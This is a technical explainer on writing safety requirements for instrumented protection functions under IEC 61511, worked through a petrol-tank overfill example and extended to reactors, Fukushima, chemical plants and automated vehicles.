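Company A reached its low figure by splitting each cause into steps and multiplying their probabilities. For a ship carrying too much fuel, it multiplied 14 deliveries by 0.001 for wrong documents, 0.001 for a failed independent check and 0.1 for an operator failing to notice. This gives 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, or if each probability already allows for the errors before it. A checker who reads the same wrong document as the first person will probably make the same mistake. Chambers and colleagues concluded that Company A's frequencies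 were too low.

Company B used a recognised method for estimating human error and took its own site's conditions into account. Its estimate for the probability of selecting the wrong tank, 0.0037, is close to the 0.004 assumed for the example tank. However, it put the probability of miscalculating the free space in a tank at 0.048, and this error accounts for 9.2 of its 11.8 events a year. The reviewers thought Company B might have been too cautious. If the 0.048 applied to the example tank, its 52 deliveries would produce 2.5 demands a year from this error alone, so the estimate of 0.5 could easily be several times too low. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its result depended on an assumption.

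Company A treated the alarm more cautiously than the limit requires. It assumed a failure probability of 0.1 for the equipment and another 0.1 for the operator, for a combined failure probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. On the example tank, this would nearly double the demand rate on the trip, to 0.1 a year.

The reviewers worked only from documents and warned that some of their comments might be wrong for a particular site. The sample also cannot show how common these faults were across the industry. Despite the poor figures, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement protection system with a safety integrity level, which the reviewers considered a good position.

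### Comparing the estimate with experience

IEC requires the site to compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. On the example tank, waiting for trips would take too long, since the estimate predicts only one in 20 years, but high-level alarms provide earlier evidence. If uncontrolled fills occur 0.5 times a year, the probability of three or more in one year is about 1.4%, so three genuine high-level alarms within a year would be a good reason to redo the estimate.

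Recorded equipment faults are also useful evidence. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the day of the explosion. That is about 50 times a year, over 500 times the lowest failure rate that IEC allows for an ordinary control system. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, staff did not enter these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. Supervisors could often free the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, so each failure looked minor.

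The number of deliveries can also change without anyone reopening the assessment. Buncefield's throughput had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, much of it after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. If deliveries to the example tank and its neighbour doubled to two a week, the demand rate on the trip would double to about 0.1 a year, with no change to the tank or its protection.

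## Defining the safe state

Once the hazard and the demand are on the tank's sheet, the engineers can write down the safe state, which is the condition the function must bring about. The 2003 text of IEC 61511-1, from the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines it as the state of the process when safety is achieved. For the example tank, the safe state is "no flow into the tank". "Valve closed" describes a device, so it belongs in the next row of the sheet, under output action.

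### Why "valve closed" is not a safe state

Petrol can keep entering the tank while the valve is closed. The valve's seat may be worn, someone may have left a bypass line open, or petrol may arrive from another tank through a second pipe that has no trip valve. In each case a position switch would show "closed" and the function would have met its specification, but the level would keep rising.

"Pump stopped" has the same weakness, because gravity can keep the fuel flowing. If a site uses the supply pump as the final element, the Health and Safety Executive therefore wants someone to close an isolation valve by hand after the pump stops.

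Part 2 of the standard, which gives guidance, illustrates the two levels with a pressure vessel. The safety function is to prevent the pressure from exceeding 100 bar, and the safety instrumented function is to close a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar. Taken literally, the example does not work, because the pressure can rise above 100 bar during those 5 seconds. This flaw is visible only because the example states both the goal for the process and the action of the valve.

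Part 2 mixes the levels in places. It advises engineers to define the safe state by the flows to start or stop, the valves to open or close, and the condition of pumps and other rotating equipment. Designers need this information to know which valve to buy, and technicians need it to know what to test. The tank's sheet records it in a separate row for the output action.

That row should list only the actions the safe state needs. Kenexis recommends the minimum set sufficient for the specific hazard. In its example, a fired heater shuts down by closing two valves in the fuel line and opening a bleed valve between them. Closing the two valves prevents the explosion, so it belongs to the function, while opening the bleed valve is only part of an orderly shutdown. Extra actions make the reliability target harder to meet. If a function needs ten valves to move and each fails independently on 0.3%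 of demands, the function fails on about 3% of demands.

### How tight and for how long

According to Kenexis, which quotes the 2016 edition, the definition requires a stable state in which the function has avoided or sufficiently mitigated the hazardous event. "No flow" therefore needs figures for how much leakage the tank can accept and how long the state must last.

Some processes can accept considerable flow. In Part 2's example of a steam-heated boiler, cutting the steam to below 10% within one minute may be enough. On the example tank, suppose 40 mm of height, or 20 m³, remains below the overfill level once the valve has closed. A 10% flow, or 2 m³ a minute, would fill that space in ten minutes.

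The permitted leakage is the remaining volume divided by the time for which the state must hold. If operators need up to 24 hours to close a hand valve or lower the level, 20 m³ allows a leak of about 0.8 m³ an hour. Petrol also expands by roughly 0.1% per degree, so a full tank that warms by one degree needs about 10 m³ of the space even with no flow at all. That halves the permitted leak to about 0.4 m³ an hour, or 0.03% of full flow. The entry could read:

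> No petrol enters the tank by any route, apart from leakage of at most 0.4 m³ an hour. The level stays below 20.00 m for at least 24 hours without further action.

A position switch cannot confirm such a small leak, so the site has to test the valve for leakage. The condition also lasts without further control once the valve has closed, whereas some processes need continued control to stay in a safe state.

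### Loss of power

A spring pushes the example tank's valve closed, and compressed air acting on a piston holds it open. A solenoid valve, which is a small electrically operated valve, admits the air while current flows. In a trip, the logic solver cuts the current, the solenoid valve releases the air and the spring closes the main valve. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip. An energise-to-trip valve, by contrast, needs power to reach its safe position.

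| Fault | De-energise-to-trip | Energise-to-trip |
|---|---|---|
| The wire to the solenoid valve breaks | Valve closes | Valve stays open and cannot trip |
| The compressed air fails | Valve closes | Valve stays open and cannot trip |
| The controller's output sticks on | Valve stays open and cannot trip | Valve closes |
| The main valve jams open | Valve stays open and cannot trip | Valve stays open and cannot trip |

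De-energise-to-trip makes many common faults safe, since a broken wire or a lost air supply has the same effect as a trip command, but it does not protect against a jammed valve. Kenexis rejects "fail-safe" as a specification because every valve has some dangerous failures, and asks engineers to state instead which way each component moves when it loses power.

Energise-to-trip can still be the better choice where a false trip does serious damage. Kenexis gives the example of the emergency vent valve on a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks down heavy oil. Opening the valve stops a runaway reaction, but also damages equipment and sends a large amount of flammable gas to the flare. Designers therefore often use a spring to keep the valve closed and air pressure to open it. For energise-to-trip designs, the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards requires monitoring for broken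 circuits, a back-up power supply and detection of power loss. Existing fuel tanks often also need power to trip, because a motor-driven valve may stay where it is when the electricity fails. For these valves, the Health and Safety Executive asks for a back-up supply and an alert to the operator.

### Manual shutdown and reset

A controller output that sticks on can prevent a de-energise-to-trip valve from tripping. According to Kenexis, the rule that manual shutdown must work without the logic solver originated in an incident of this kind at a DuPont plant, where water flooded a controller and energised every output, and engineers had to pull out the wires by hand. The story is second-hand, but the fault is plausible. A switch in the wire between the controller and the solenoid valve solves the problem, because opening it cuts the current whatever the controller does.

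Kenexis expects the next edition of IEC 61511 to drop the words "independent of the logic solver". Many plants already use a button on the operator's screen, which is much cheaper than running a separate wire to every valve. A manual switch is useless where the hazard develops too fast for an operator to respond, such as in a turbine that can destroy itself in under a second. On the example tank, an operator has several minutes after the alarm and one valve needs only one switch, so an independent switch is worth having. But it does not count as a second protection layer, because it relies on the same valve as the automatic trip.

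A latching valve stays closed after a trip until someone resets it. The Health and Safety Executive rules out automatic reset of the final element on fuel tanks. Kenexis would consider automatic reset only where leaving a valve in its safe position for a long time could create a new hazard. Otherwise, it recommends resetting each final element separately, so that one button does not move a dozen valves at once.

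The location of the reset matters too. Some solenoid valves have a latch that a person must lift at the valve, and Kenexis recounts an Ohio ice storm that froze every such latch. On the example tank, a reset from the control room also avoids sending someone to a tank that may have just overflowed. The sheet should allow the reset only after an operator has found the cause and brought the level back below the normal fill level of 19.44 m.

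### When stopping the flow creates a demand elsewhere

Closing the inlet valve protects the tank, but the ship or distant refinery supplying the petrol must also stop pumping, or pressure will rise in the pipeline or in the flexible hose between ship and shore. A valve that closes quickly can also cause a pressure surge, so the Health and Safety Executive accepts slower closure where necessary, provided the tank has room for the petrol that arrives in the meantime.

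The safe state for overfill can therefore place a demand on another party's protection. The ship should already have over-pressure protection, which the Health and Safety Executive makes the responsibility of the shipping company and the ship's owner. The terminal must tell the shipping company that an automatic shutdown may happen at any time.

False trips also place demands on the supplier's protection. Real demands on the tank's trip are expected about 0.05 times a year. If the valve also closes by mistake during a delivery once in ten years, this tank places up to 0.15 demands a year on the supplier's protection. Two-thirds of these come from closures that were "safe" failures for the tank.

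Diverting the flow to another tank avoids stopping the pipeline, and the Health and Safety Executive accepts it as a form of overfill prevention. But the second tank can also overfill, so it needs enough free space and its own protection. If a site can demonstrate that an independent automatic trip on an existing tank would create more serious risks elsewhere, it may use other measures. These must still include overfill protection of at least SIL 1 and reduce the risk to the same extent.

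### States that are safe alone and dangerous together

The specification must also identify safe states that create a hazard when they occur together, such as several vessels venting to one flare, which burns the gas they release. If too many vent at once, the pressure in the shared pipe rises, and a vessel that needs to vent may be unable to. Kenexis explains that this vessel can then burst, even though every function has taken the correct action for its own hazard.

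Teams easily miss such combinations because a risk analysis normally follows one accident from its cause to its consequence. Kenexis recommends asking about them separately in the hazard study and adding a safety function if the answer reveals a problem. In its second example, oil from an overfull separator at an oil field goes to an emergency storage tank. That tank can also fill, so another function has to shut the wells.

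A de-energise-to-trip design puts every function that loses power into its safe state, so a site-wide power failure can open all the vents at once. An engineer who assumed that the trips were independent would badly underestimate how often this happens.

The standard has a separate entry for dangerous combinations of outputs. For example, if every tank at a depot closed its inlet while the supply pump kept running, the pump would be pumping against a closed line. Kenexis has seen only a handful of real cases in which a trip created a new hazard this way, but still recommends that the team check the outputs one at a time.

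### When the function itself is faulty

If the tank's high-level sensor fails, the protection is lost, even if the petrol is well below the top. Once the logic solver detects the failure, the site can stop the delivery or continue with compensating measures, which are temporary safeguards that replace the lost protection until someone has repaired the fault.

For a function that acts on demand, the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards sets conditions for running the process while a fault is repaired, and these depend on redundancy. If the equipment can tolerate one fault, the process may continue during the repair. For example, if two of three sensors must agree before a trip, the remaining two can still trip the valve when one fails. Without redundancy, other measures must reduce risk at least as much as the healthy system does, and the site must write them into its operating and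 maintenance procedures. In both cases, the repair must be finished within the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation.

The 2016 edition is much shorter and requires compensating measures that maintain safe operation, or a move to a safe state if safe operation is impossible. Kenexis considers the content unchanged, but the wording it reads out no longer contains the explicit condition of equal risk reduction. According to a note, the choice can depend on the required integrity, the tolerable risk, the redundancy, the expected repair time and the other protection layers. A site that wants a firm criterion would benefit from keeping the older condition in its own specification.

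The case for continuing to run after a fault is strongest where a shutdown is costly and a smaller change removes much of the danger. Kenexis gives the example of a refinery unit that turns toxic hydrogen sulphide into sulphur. Operators add pure oxygen to increase the unit's capacity, but this also makes a catalyst fire more likely, so a high-temperature trip guards against one. If the temperature sensor fails, operators can shut off the extra oxygen and keep the unit running on air, whereas a full shutdown might stop the whole refinery. The fault alarm that prompts them to do this is then part of the safety instrumented system, so it must reach them even if the basic control system has failed.

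A person can also stand in for a failed sensor for a short time. The plan must then name the measurement to watch, who will watch it, the value at which to act and the action to take. Kenexis calls for someone with no other duties, and for an action point that is reached earlier than the automatic trip point, because people react more slowly. It is feasible to watch a gauge for an hour but not for 72 hours, the repair limit that almost everyone uses. That limit is common partly because it lets a fault found on Friday evening wait until Monday.

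None of this works if nobody learns of the fault. Sensors commonly send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps and signal their own failure by dropping to 3.7. A controller that treated 3.7 as an ordinary reading would calculate that the tank was empty and would not trip. Kenexis reports that many plants take credit for fault detection in their calculations even though the alarm isn't sent to anyone. The 2016 edition requires proof tests of these alarms, but many test procedures omit them.

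For the example tank, stopping deliveries is safer than continuing with a trip known to be dead. The trip faces 0.05 demands a year, so a week of deliveries without it carries about a 0.001 chance of an overfill. A working trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 fails on only one demand in 200, so that week carries as much overfill risk as 200 normal weeks, or nearly four years. An operator watching the level cannot fully make up for this, because the Health and Safety Executive limits a function that depends on a person to SIL 1, whose lowest failure probability is 0.01.

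Stopping also costs little, since the tank can go on supplying petrol while nobody fills it. The pipeline has to withstand an automatic closure anyway, because a real high level would cause one. The entry for detected faults could read:

A detected fault in the sensor or logic solver closes the filling valve. If the valve is faulty, an alarm in the safety instrumented system alerts the operator, who tells the supplier to stop pumping and closes the hand valve. No delivery starts until the repaired function has passed a test.

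## Specifying functions for processes that cannot simply be stopped

Once its filling valve has closed, the example tank stays safe for the next 24 hours without power or attention. Other processes stay dangerous after a shutdown because they go on producing heat or because someone's life depends on a machine that keeps running. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards allows for this in a note to its definition of the safe state. According to the note, some safe states exist only while the process is under continuous control, for a short or an indefinite period.

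HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for major hazard sites, calls a protective action passive if it only isolates the plant or removes power. Active protection, such as emergency cooling, must continue running to keep the process safe. It relies heavily on electricity, compressed air and water, so HSE counts every such supply as part of the protective system.

### What has to keep working, and for how long

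| Process | What must keep working | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor after shutdown | Removal of the remaining heat | Days at least, with a falling heat load |
| Exothermic reaction, which gives off heat | Cooling and stirring | Until the reactants are used up or an inhibitor has stopped the reaction |
| Ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe | Flow of air and oxygen | Until the patient breathes unaided or someone takes over by hand |
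| Drilling vessel holding position over a well | Thrusters, their power and the position sensors | Until the crew has sealed the well and disconnected the vessel |
| Vehicle in traffic | Sensing, steering and brakes | Until the vehicle has stopped in a suitable place |

The vessel and the vehicle can each reach a state that needs no further power, but getting there takes time. A pipe called a riser connects the drilling vessel to the well, and if the thrusters fail, the vessel can drift far enough to break the riser. Once the crew has sealed the well and released the riser, drifting no longer threatens the well. The thrusters therefore have to keep working until the riser is disconnected, no matter how much drilling remains. For the patient, there may be no such state, and an interruption of a few minutes can be fatal.

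Stopping the feed to an exothermic reaction does little if all the reactants are already in the vessel. If cooling fails, the reaction gets hotter and speeds up, which releases heat even faster. In one such accident, at T2 Laboratories in Florida on 19 December 2007, the operator had someone report a cooling problem at 1:23 pm and the reactor burst at 1:33, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, lists four deaths and 32 injuries. Ten minutes is too short to repair a cooling system, so any back-up would have had to be ready beforehand.

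### Decay heat in a nuclear reactor

Control rods stop the chain reaction in a reactor within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying, and their heat can melt the fuel if nothing removes it. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the previous power immediately after shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Lower figures are also in common use, and the table gives both sets for a reactor that was producing 1,000 MW of heat.

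| Time after shutdown | Share of previous power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.5–7% | 65–70 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.5–2% | 15–20 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4–1% | 4–10 MW |

Part of the difference comes from how long the reactor ran beforehand. The Way–Wigner formula, an approximation from 1948, takes this into account:

P(t)/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2],

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t the number of seconds since shutdown and T the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of running, it gives about 1.1% at one hour, 0.5% at one day and 0.3% at three days. Even with an endless run before shutdown it gives only 0.7% at one day, so the 1% figure looks cautious.

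Boiling away a kilogram of hot water takes about 2.26 MJ, so 4 MW boils off about 6 tonnes an hour and 10 MW about 16 tonnes. The specified water reserve for the second day would therefore be 2.5 times as large if it were based on the higher figure. Because the heat declines slowly, a reactor that has gone a day without trouble still needs tonnes of water every hour.

### Fukushima: a successful shutdown followed by three meltdowns

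Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, all the control rods went in automatically and the three reactors shut down safely. The earthquake had cut the outside power supply, but the emergency diesel generators started and the reactors' cooling systems worked. A function specified as "insert the control rods when the ground shakes" would have met its specification.

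About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the second tsunami wave, 14–15 m high, overwhelmed a sea wall designed for 5.5 m. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that Units 1 to 5 then lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, which supplied the instruments and valve controls. Three of the site's 13 diesel generators were air-cooled, so the loss of the seawater pumps did not disable them. Two of these three survived the flood but could not supply power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Only the third, at Unit 6, kept supplying power.

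Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in tanks of water, condensed and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. But the pipes also had isolation valves, which closed on loss of control power so that a broken pipe could not release radioactive steam. When the batteries failed, these valves closed and shut off the cooling.

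Investigators disagree about whether the condenser was running when the tsunami arrived. Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017) says that it worked normally until the loss of power closed its valves, and that it would have run for about eight more hours, delaying the meltdown, if the valves had stayed in position. According to the IAEA, operators had closed an outer valve just before the tsunami, as their procedures required, because the reactor was cooling too fast. At 18:18, when some indicator lamps worked again, they tried to reopen the line but got no cooling, which suggested that valves further in were closed.

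If the IAEA is right, valves that stayed in position would have left the reactor uncooled for more than two hours but might have allowed a restart at 18:18. The design was a poor choice on either account. No one had a reliable indication that cooling had stopped, and the site director recognised it at about 23:50, eight hours after the tsunami.

Eight hours of cooling would not have been enough by itself. The first water from a fire engine reached the Unit 1 reactor 12.5 hours after the power failed, and workers needed nearly 24 hours to connect temporary power. An explosion wrecked that connection within minutes. The IAEA reports that the time a nuclear plant can survive without alternating current is generally set at between 4 and 72 hours, based mainly on how long restoring power should take, but at Fukushima the flood that cut the power also blocked the repair.

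Unit 2 shows that a long running time may not be enough. Its steam-driven cooling pump ran for about 70 hours, while the designers had expected at least four. The Science Council of Japan considers this enough time to plan and act, but the staff did not manage to vent the containment, and explosions at the neighbouring units disrupted work on alternative cooling.

### The minimal risk condition of a self-driving car

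For a car, the best safe state depends on where it is and what has failed. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or, if enough of its equipment still works, drive back to a depot. Stops that meet the definition are not all equally safe, because a stationary car is a smaller hazard on a hard shoulder than in a tunnel or on a railway crossing.

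UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, specifies how the system reaches a safe state. The system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request, although it may start at once after a severe failure. It then slows the car with the hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

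At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 m in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 m. Removing power when the fault appears would leave the car at motorway speed with nobody steering, so the sensors, steering and brakes have to work for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the request.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked them. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Waiting for advice is sensible for one car at one broken light, but when a whole district loses power, it fills the junctions with stationary cars when fire engines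 may need to get through.

Moving can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 m while attempting to pull over. Cruise's recall notice attributed this to software that had classified the crash as a side impact. The software had a ranking of safe states, but it selected one using this incorrect classification.

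A specification for such a vehicle therefore needs to state the conditions for each fallback as well as an order of preference. Reaching the shoulder requires sensors that can detect traffic beside and behind the car, whereas stopping in lane may need only the brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane. If the rear sensor has failed, the shoulder may no longer be the better choice.

### Starting a machine instead of removing power

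Cooling, injecting an inhibitor and running a thruster are protective actions that need energy. *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, rightly says that the team should first determine which action makes the process safe, which then determines whether power is needed. The earlier rule of thumb, that a valve should move to its safe position when power fails, isn't enough if one valve protects against two hazards, as at Unit 1, where closing the valves was the right response to a broken pipe but not to a hot reactor.

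An energise-to-trip circuit can fail silently, because a broken wire looks the same as a circuit waiting for a command. The standard requires a way to detect such breaks. One option is end-of-line monitoring, in which a resistor at the far end of the wire lets a small current flow all the time. With 24 volts and 10,000 ohms, the current is 2.4 milliamps, which is too little to operate the starter. If the wire breaks, the current drops to zero and an alarm sounds. The monitor checks only the wire, so it does not detect a seized pump.

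Part of the function can still fail in the safe direction. If a relay starts the pump whenever its signal disappears, a broken wire starts the cooling, and only the pump needs a dependable supply. This arrangement will occasionally start cooling when it isn't wanted, which can also cause harm. The operators of Unit 1, for example, interrupted their condenser to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress.

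The success criterion should describe the effect on the process. HSE recommends measuring the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether the pump has stopped, and measuring the torque on a stirrer instead of its speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns. These instruments also need back-up power, so that a power failure does not leave operators without both the cooling and the means of noticing its loss.

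Back-up power is useful only if it survives the event that makes it necessary. The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, stored organic peroxides, some of which catch fire unless they stay below 0 °C. The plant had several fallbacks, but all were exposed to the same floodwater. In 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the plant's main and back-up power, as the CSB describes. ISHN's *CSB to chem companies*, a trade press report, adds that the generators stood 2 feet above the ground and the water nearby rose past 3 feet. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but three could not reach high ground, flooded and failed. The first peroxide burned less than 72 hours after the flooding began.

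### Mission time and degraded modes

The tank's sheet needs two additional rows for a process like this. The mission time is how long the function must keep working after it starts, until the process reaches a condition that needs no power or another system has demonstrably taken over. The figure to justify is the time needed to arrange that other system, allowing for delays from blocked roads and staff busy with another unit. HSE wants a test to confirm that reserves have their designed capacity, so a calculation from the size of the fuel tank or battery isn't enough.

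The other row lists the degraded modes, which are the ways of continuing with less equipment, in order of preference. For a cooling system the entry might read:

An electric pump on the normal power supply provides cooling first, followed by the same pump on the diesel generator, then a steam-driven pump with battery power for its controls, and finally a fire engine, after the reactor pressure has been lowered. Each mode continues until measured flow confirms that the next is working, unless continuing is more dangerous than a gap in cooling.

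The last sentence comes from what happened at Unit 3. After 14 hours on a steam-driven emergency pump, the operators feared that its turbine would break and release radioactive steam outside the containment. They switched it off, expecting to use a diesel fire pump at low pressure. The relief valves that should have kept the pressure low then failed to open, the pressure rose too high for the fire pump, and attempts to restart the first pump failed. The reactor had no cooling for more than four hours. The operators' fear was reasonable, but they gave up a working mode of cooling before testing whether the relief valves needed for the next one would open.

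The specified response to a detected fault also has to be different for these processes. On the example tank, a detected sensor fault closes the valve. If a cooling pump fails, stopping the process does not remove the heat, so the "specified action" that IEC 61511 requires has to be another means of cooling. A single pump with no alternative cannot meet that requirement, however good its diagnostics are.

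IEC 61511 does not cover nuclear power stations. Their control systems have a separate standard, IEC 61513, now in its third edition (IEC, 2026), which also calls for complete and precise requirements derived from the plant's safety goals.

### Failing to start and failing while running

A pump that starts can still break down before the end of its mission, so the specification needs a failure rate while running as well as a probability of failing to start. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start on 1% of demands and, once running, fails at a rate of 0.0001 an hour. Both figures are assumptions. Over 72 hours, the probability that it fails to complete its mission is

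0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − e^(−0.0001 × 72)) ≈ 0.017.

A second identical pump, able to provide all the cooling alone, helps less than one might expect. If 5% of failures have a common cause that disables both pumps, and the rest are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.0171 + (0.95 × 0.0171)² ≈ 0.0011.

If the two pumps failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0003. Common causes therefore account for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. A third identical pump would reduce the total only to about 0.0009 if the same causes disabled it too. Separating the two pumps, or using different types, would reduce it more. If common causes accounted for 1% of each pump's failures, the total for two pumps would fall to about 0.0005.

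| Mission time | One pump fails | Both pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 72 hours | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| 30 days | 0.079 | 0.0095 |

Extending the mission from three days to 30 makes the same pair over eight times as likely to fail. The last row is pessimistic because the calculation allows no repairs, and a crew could often repair one pump while the other ran. They might not be able to do so on a flooded or contaminated site.

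The figures also affect the proof test. Starting the pump and running it for ten minutes tests the 0.01 figure but gives very little evidence about the next 72 hours. A pump with a bearing that overheats after three hours would pass this test every time, so the site also needs occasional long runs at full load.

If a process needs cooling all year round, the probability of failing to start hardly matters, and the function belongs in continuous mode. For that mode, the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows at most 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour at SIL 1, the lowest level. One pump with the assumed failure rate fails ten times as often as this limit allows.

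### Changing the process instead of adding pumps

Some processes can be redesigned so that stopping becomes safe. Suppose a batch of reactants would heat itself by 150 °C if it all reacted without cooling. The plant can instead add one reactant slowly, so that no more than a tenth of the batch is waiting to react at any moment. If the cooling fails and the feed valve closes, the unreacted material can then heat the batch by only about 15 °C. The protective function is a valve that closes on loss of power, like the one on the fuel tank. Batches may take longer, and reactant can accumulate unnoticed if the mixture is too cold to react, so the plant needs to confirm that the reaction is keeping up with the feed.

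That option does not exist for decay heat, which nobody can switch off. A designer can still replace pumps with gravity and natural circulation. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to remove decay heat for 72 hours without alternating current or operator action, partly with water from a tank above the containment, which someone then has to refill. Using gravity and natural circulation removes the pump failures from the calculation above, but some valves must still move. The condenser at Unit 1 also worked by gravity, and it failed because of its valves. Natural circulation also has little force to overcome a blockage or trapped gas.

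On an existing plant, more reliable active protection is often cheaper than redesign, and a second pump reduces the assumed failure probability about fifteenfold. But the second pump does little against a flood, a wrong valve design or any other cause that both pumps share. The standard describes an inherently safe process as the best solution in most situations. Under the standard, teams that arrive at SIL 4 should consider changing the process or adding other layers. For a new plant, changing the process is worth considering well below SIL 4, because moving a tank uphill or holding less reactive material costs least before construction. For an existing plant, the money may be better spent moving the second pump's switchgear out of the basement.

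## Setting the required response time

The response time on the tank's sheet runs from the trip point to the safe state. The flow has to stop before the level reaches 20.00 m, so the process limits how long the response can take. Engineers call the time available the process safety time, but they disagree about when it starts.

### Two starting points for the process safety time

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines the process safety time as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the function does not act. Primatech quotes a note that this time is a property of the process only, so a faster valve does not change it. Offshore Norge (2020), in its guideline for the Norwegian petroleum industry, and EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, give almost the same definition. The generic standard, IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog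 Devices' *The Importance of Time*, ends the period earlier, when the protective action has to be complete. The difference hardly matters for the tank, where the level stops rising when the flow stops, but it can matter for a reactor, which can keep heating up after a trip.

Other engineers measure process safety time from the trip point. Dearden (2022) does so in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for the Institute of Measurement and Control, because nobody may know when the initiating event happened. Chittibabu and Thakore use the same starting point for gas liquefaction plants in *Time to Consequence Simulation in LNG Facility*. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF response time*, the handbook for a safety-management program, also uses it. Akintoye and Harrow (2016) quote the IEC definition in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* and then calculate from the alarm setting. Readers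 can therefore compare two published process safety times only if both sources state the starting point.

If the example tank's control system fails to stop a transfer at 19.44 m, the tank overfills 14 minutes later at full flow. But if an operator sends a delivery to the wrong tank, the failure happens when the transfer starts, perhaps hours before the overflow. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck about two and a half hours before petrol came out of the roof. The time from the trip point to overfill at full flow is the same in all these cases, because the function cannot act until the level reaches that point.

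The time from the failure is still useful for checking that there is time for each safeguard to act in turn. If the trip acts two minutes before overfill, the 14 minutes divide into five before the alarm, seven for the operator to respond and two for the function.

### The wording of IEC 61511 and the proposed change

The 2016 edition requires the specification to define the response time each function needs to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. This is correct if read carefully, because the time before the trip also uses up part of the 14 minutes. But a designer can easily make the mistake of comparing the equipment's response time with the whole period. A function that takes seven minutes would then be accepted, even if it trips only two minutes before overfill and lets petrol escape for five minutes, which at full flow is 100 m³.

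The IEC 61511 committee discussed this problem at a meeting in Houston in late 2024. Ed Marszal, a committee member and the president of Kenexis, said in January 2025 that the next edition would use a new term for the requirement, "maximum equipment response time", which covers only the time available to the function's equipment. According to the summary of his podcast, the term "process safety time" will be dropped, but in the recording he says the committee will keep it because so many people use it. Until that edition appears, the 2016 wording applies.

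In Marszal's example, a reactor's coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while, then the reactor warms through its normal operating range and eventually reaches the trip temperature. The function still cannot react, because the sensor sits in a thermowell, a metal sleeve that has to warm up first. Marszal counts the maximum equipment response time from when the inside of the sleeve reaches the trip temperature.

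Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, instead counts the sleeve's delay as part of the function's response. Either method works if the engineer counts the delay once. The delay can be missed if the process engineer leaves it to the instrument engineer, who starts the calculation at the sensor's reading. The response time on the tank's sheet starts from the actual level of the petrol, so it includes any delay in the sensor.

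### A response-time budget for the tank

According to the Health and Safety Executive, a well-designed and well-maintained system on a tank of this size takes two minutes from the trip to stop the flow completely. This includes time to close a second, remotely operated valve from the control room if the first does not close. The guidance does not divide the two minutes further, so the division below is an assumption.

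| Step | Assumed time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the level and filtering the signal | 10 s | 10 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 11 s |
| Closing the filling valve | 45 s | 56 s |
| Residual flow from the pipe | 4 s | 60 s |
| Closing the second valve if the first fails | 60 s | 120 s |

Filtering smooths out the effect of waves on the petrol's surface, which could otherwise cause false trips. The residual flow is petrol that drains into the tank from the pipe between the closed valve and the tank. Four seconds at full flow is 1.3 m³, enough to fill about 11 m of pipe, assuming an inside diameter of 0.4 m. A valve further from the tank would need a larger allowance unless the pipe stays full.

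Closing the valve takes most of the automatic part of the response time. Kenexis's rule of thumb is that a valve moves about an inch a second, so 16 seconds would be normal for this pipe, which is about 16 inches across. The budget allows 45 seconds because fast closure can damage the pipe. It also includes full flow for the whole 45 seconds, which is cautious, but less so than it looks, because many valves hardly reduce the flow until they are nearly shut.

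Kenexis objects to specifications that give only a total response time, because the valve vendor needs to know how fast the valve itself must close. Kenexis uses a default of ten seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the final element. Engineers then check each function and record exceptions, such as a 30-inch valve that needs 30 seconds or a compressor that must trip within a second or two. The tank would also be an exception.

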